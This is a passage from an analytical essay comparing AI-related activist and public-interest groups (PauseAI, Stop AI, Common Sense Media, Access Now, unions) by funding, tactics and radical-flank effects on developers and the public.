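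Other critics left DeepMind instead. Rishub Jain took part in the union drive, resigned in May and co-founded Sampura Research, a nonprofit with funding from Coefficient Giving. According to NDTV Profit, Sampura is building a system that combines human and AI judgement to help companies oversee their models. Its other founder says it is less focused on specific harms such as military use. Jain thus moved from confronting a developer to doing work that developers may welcome, without taking a developer's money. Researchers surveying Sampura would find a cooperative group and could easily miss Jain's earlier activism.

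### Public-interest groups that joined, left or protested

Access Now, an international group that defends human rights online, tried working with companies through the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that Amazon, Facebook, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016 to develop good practice in AI. Access Now resigned from the partnership in 2020. It explained that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" there and that it had not found that the partnership changed its member companies' attitudes, as Green (2021) recounts in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*.

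The resignation was public criticism of a forum, so it counts as step 3 at most in relation to the forum's member companies. It also happened two years before ChatGPT's release, so it is weak evidence of how Access Now treats any particular developer in 2026.

When Common Sense Media and OpenAI agreed on their joint ballot measure in January 2026, Common Sense Media could offer to withdraw its competing measure, and both stood to gain from avoiding an expensive contest. Access Now had less to bargain with, because it could offer the partnership little except its continued membership. Public-interest groups can therefore bargain much as unions do, if they have something to trade and want something that one firm can grant.

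Green would probably be wary of such alliances. He argues that companies use the language of ethics to defuse criticism and resist regulation, which he calls "ethics-washing". If the joint measure left out whatever OpenAI most disliked in the bill its lobbyists opposed in 2025, the group probably conceded more than it won. Common Sense Media's later conduct is more reassuring, since its institute criticised ChatGPT for Teens in October despite its funding from the OpenAI Foundation.

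PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful models until developers can make them safely. Stop AI wants a permanent ban. A developer could not satisfy either group by changing a product or paying compensation, and even if it closed its laboratory, its competitors would keep operating.

PauseAI and Stop AI differ more in their tactics than in their demands. PauseAI relies on lobbying and legal demonstrations, which puts it at step 4 towards developers that oppose a binding pause. Stop AI's blockade of OpenAI was step 5, but its organisers have recently turned towards City Hall, which could bring the two groups' tactics closer together.

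Developers' money probably doesn't explain this difference, since neither group is known to receive any. Other donors may still matter, because a group that hopes for grants from large foundations has a reason to stay within the law. The head of PauseAI US has complained that Coefficient Giving will not fund the group. Stop AI's members may also simply be more willing to go to jail for their cause.

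Fear of AI does not reliably separate protesters from people who work with developers. More than 1,100 researchers at leading laboratories have signed a petition asking the US government to help slow AI development, according to NDTV Profit, and many of them presumably still work at those laboratories. Whether people think they can make a company safer by working with it seems to matter more. Den Hond and De Bakker's distinction between reformists and radicals fits this division better than how worried each group is.

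### What differs within each pair

| Pair | Known money from developers | What a firm could grant | View of AI | The firms' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFT and Authors Guild | AFT only | Privacy terms; payment and licences | Neither opposes AI as such | Firms courted teachers but copied authors' books without permission |
| Common Sense Media and Access Now | Common Sense Media's institute | Support for an agreed text; influence in a forum | Both want companies to change | OpenAI backed a joint measure; Access Now saw no change in companies' attitudes |
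| PauseAI and Stop AI | None for either | Very little | Both fear catastrophe, but only Stop AI wants a permanent ban | Much the same towards both |

In the first two pairs, the group with money from a developer is also the one that made a deal, as resource dependence theory predicts. But the AFT already wanted to work with the companies before it got any money from them, so the grants are at least partly a result of its cooperative stance. It then became more critical of the industry while the grants continued.

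How the firms treated each group's members better explains the first pair. The teachers partner with OpenAI and Microsoft while the authors oppose the same two firms, so the firms' identity and general reputation cannot explain the difference. The authors say the firms had already taken their work, and copyright law gave them a way to sue, whereas teachers who fear losing their jobs to AI have no such claim.

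The important difference between the Common Sense Media and Access Now cases is probably what the companies were prepared to grant. Common Sense Media might also have left the Partnership on AI, and Access Now might have accepted a good enough ballot measure. It is hard to be sure, because the cases are six years apart and involve different companies.

None of the four explanations clearly accounts for the difference between PauseAI and Stop AI. The two groups' views on breaking the law may matter more, and those views are hard to infer from funding and goals. The Midas Project and Encode also chose different tactics against OpenAI's restructuring, although both had outward goals and few staff.

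Public-interest groups can also sue. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in autumn 2026 over the hack of Hugging Face, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. But a court may decide that the group has not suffered the kind of harm required to sue. The Authors Guild has a similar but milder problem, since the judge will decide only after the main ruling whether its named plaintiffs can represent other writers.

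### Whether disruptive groups help moderate ones

A group's stance may also affect how companies and the public treat other groups, which social scientists call the radical flank effect. Disruptive protesters might make a moderate group look reasonable by comparison, or they might discredit everyone who shares their cause.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested the idea in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, reported in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal-rights or climate movement and a second group that was either moderate or radical. They supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but not when it only had radical aims.

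Two of the three researchers had earlier co-written *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), in which Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments on protests that people saw as harmful or highly disruptive, such as blocking a highway. Participants supported a movement less when it used these tactics, and in five of the six experiments they also supported its cause less. Both papers can be right, because a blockade could make a moderate group more popular than it would otherwise be while reducing support for that group's cause.

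Both papers measured the immediate opinions of people reading about protests, which may have little influence on a developer or a donor. Haines's history of the civil rights movement is more relevant to AI groups, because he found that militancy increased donations to moderate Black organisations. But that movement was far larger than Stop AI, and its militants could disrupt whole cities.

Disruption inside a company may be more effective. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that the bad publicity after Liguori's resignation might have made management more cautious with the union's organisers. If so, Liguori's public break with the company helped colleagues who were following a legal procedure. But these employees had an interest in presenting their campaign as successful, and Google may have had other reasons for caution. Disruption can also lead to punishment, as it did when Google fired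 the 28 protesters in 2024, though the firings may have persuaded other staff that they needed a union.

Green thinks pressure from outside and inside companies can work together. He argues that the most notable improvements in technology have come from collective action by activists, technology workers, journalists and scholars, rather than from individual engineers trying to design better products. His claim supports organised pressure in general, including petitions and investigative reporting as well as blockades.

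The effect of AI safety groups' protests is difficult to separate from that of other events. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. In September 2026, at least six members of Congress came to a meeting he had arranged with one of them. That month, METR and Apollo Research testified before a Senate subcommittee. Mowshowitz attributes the new interest to the Hugging Face hack and to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who feared that AI could destroy humanity. There was no comparable rush of invitations after Stop AI blockaded OpenAI 19 months earlier.

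Soares also shows that radical aims are compatible with conventional tactics. Like Stop AI, he wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, but he asks for meetings. If tactics matter more than aims, as the 2022 experiments suggest, Stop AI's blockades could make him seem more moderate even if his demands don't change.

Researchers could test this more directly by telling a randomly chosen half of participants about Stop AI's blockade, then asking all of them how much they trust a group such as METR. They could repeat the test with congressional staff and foundation officers, whose reactions matter more to most AI groups than the general public's. They should also ask about support for regulating AI, because a protest could improve METR's reputation while making a new law less likely.
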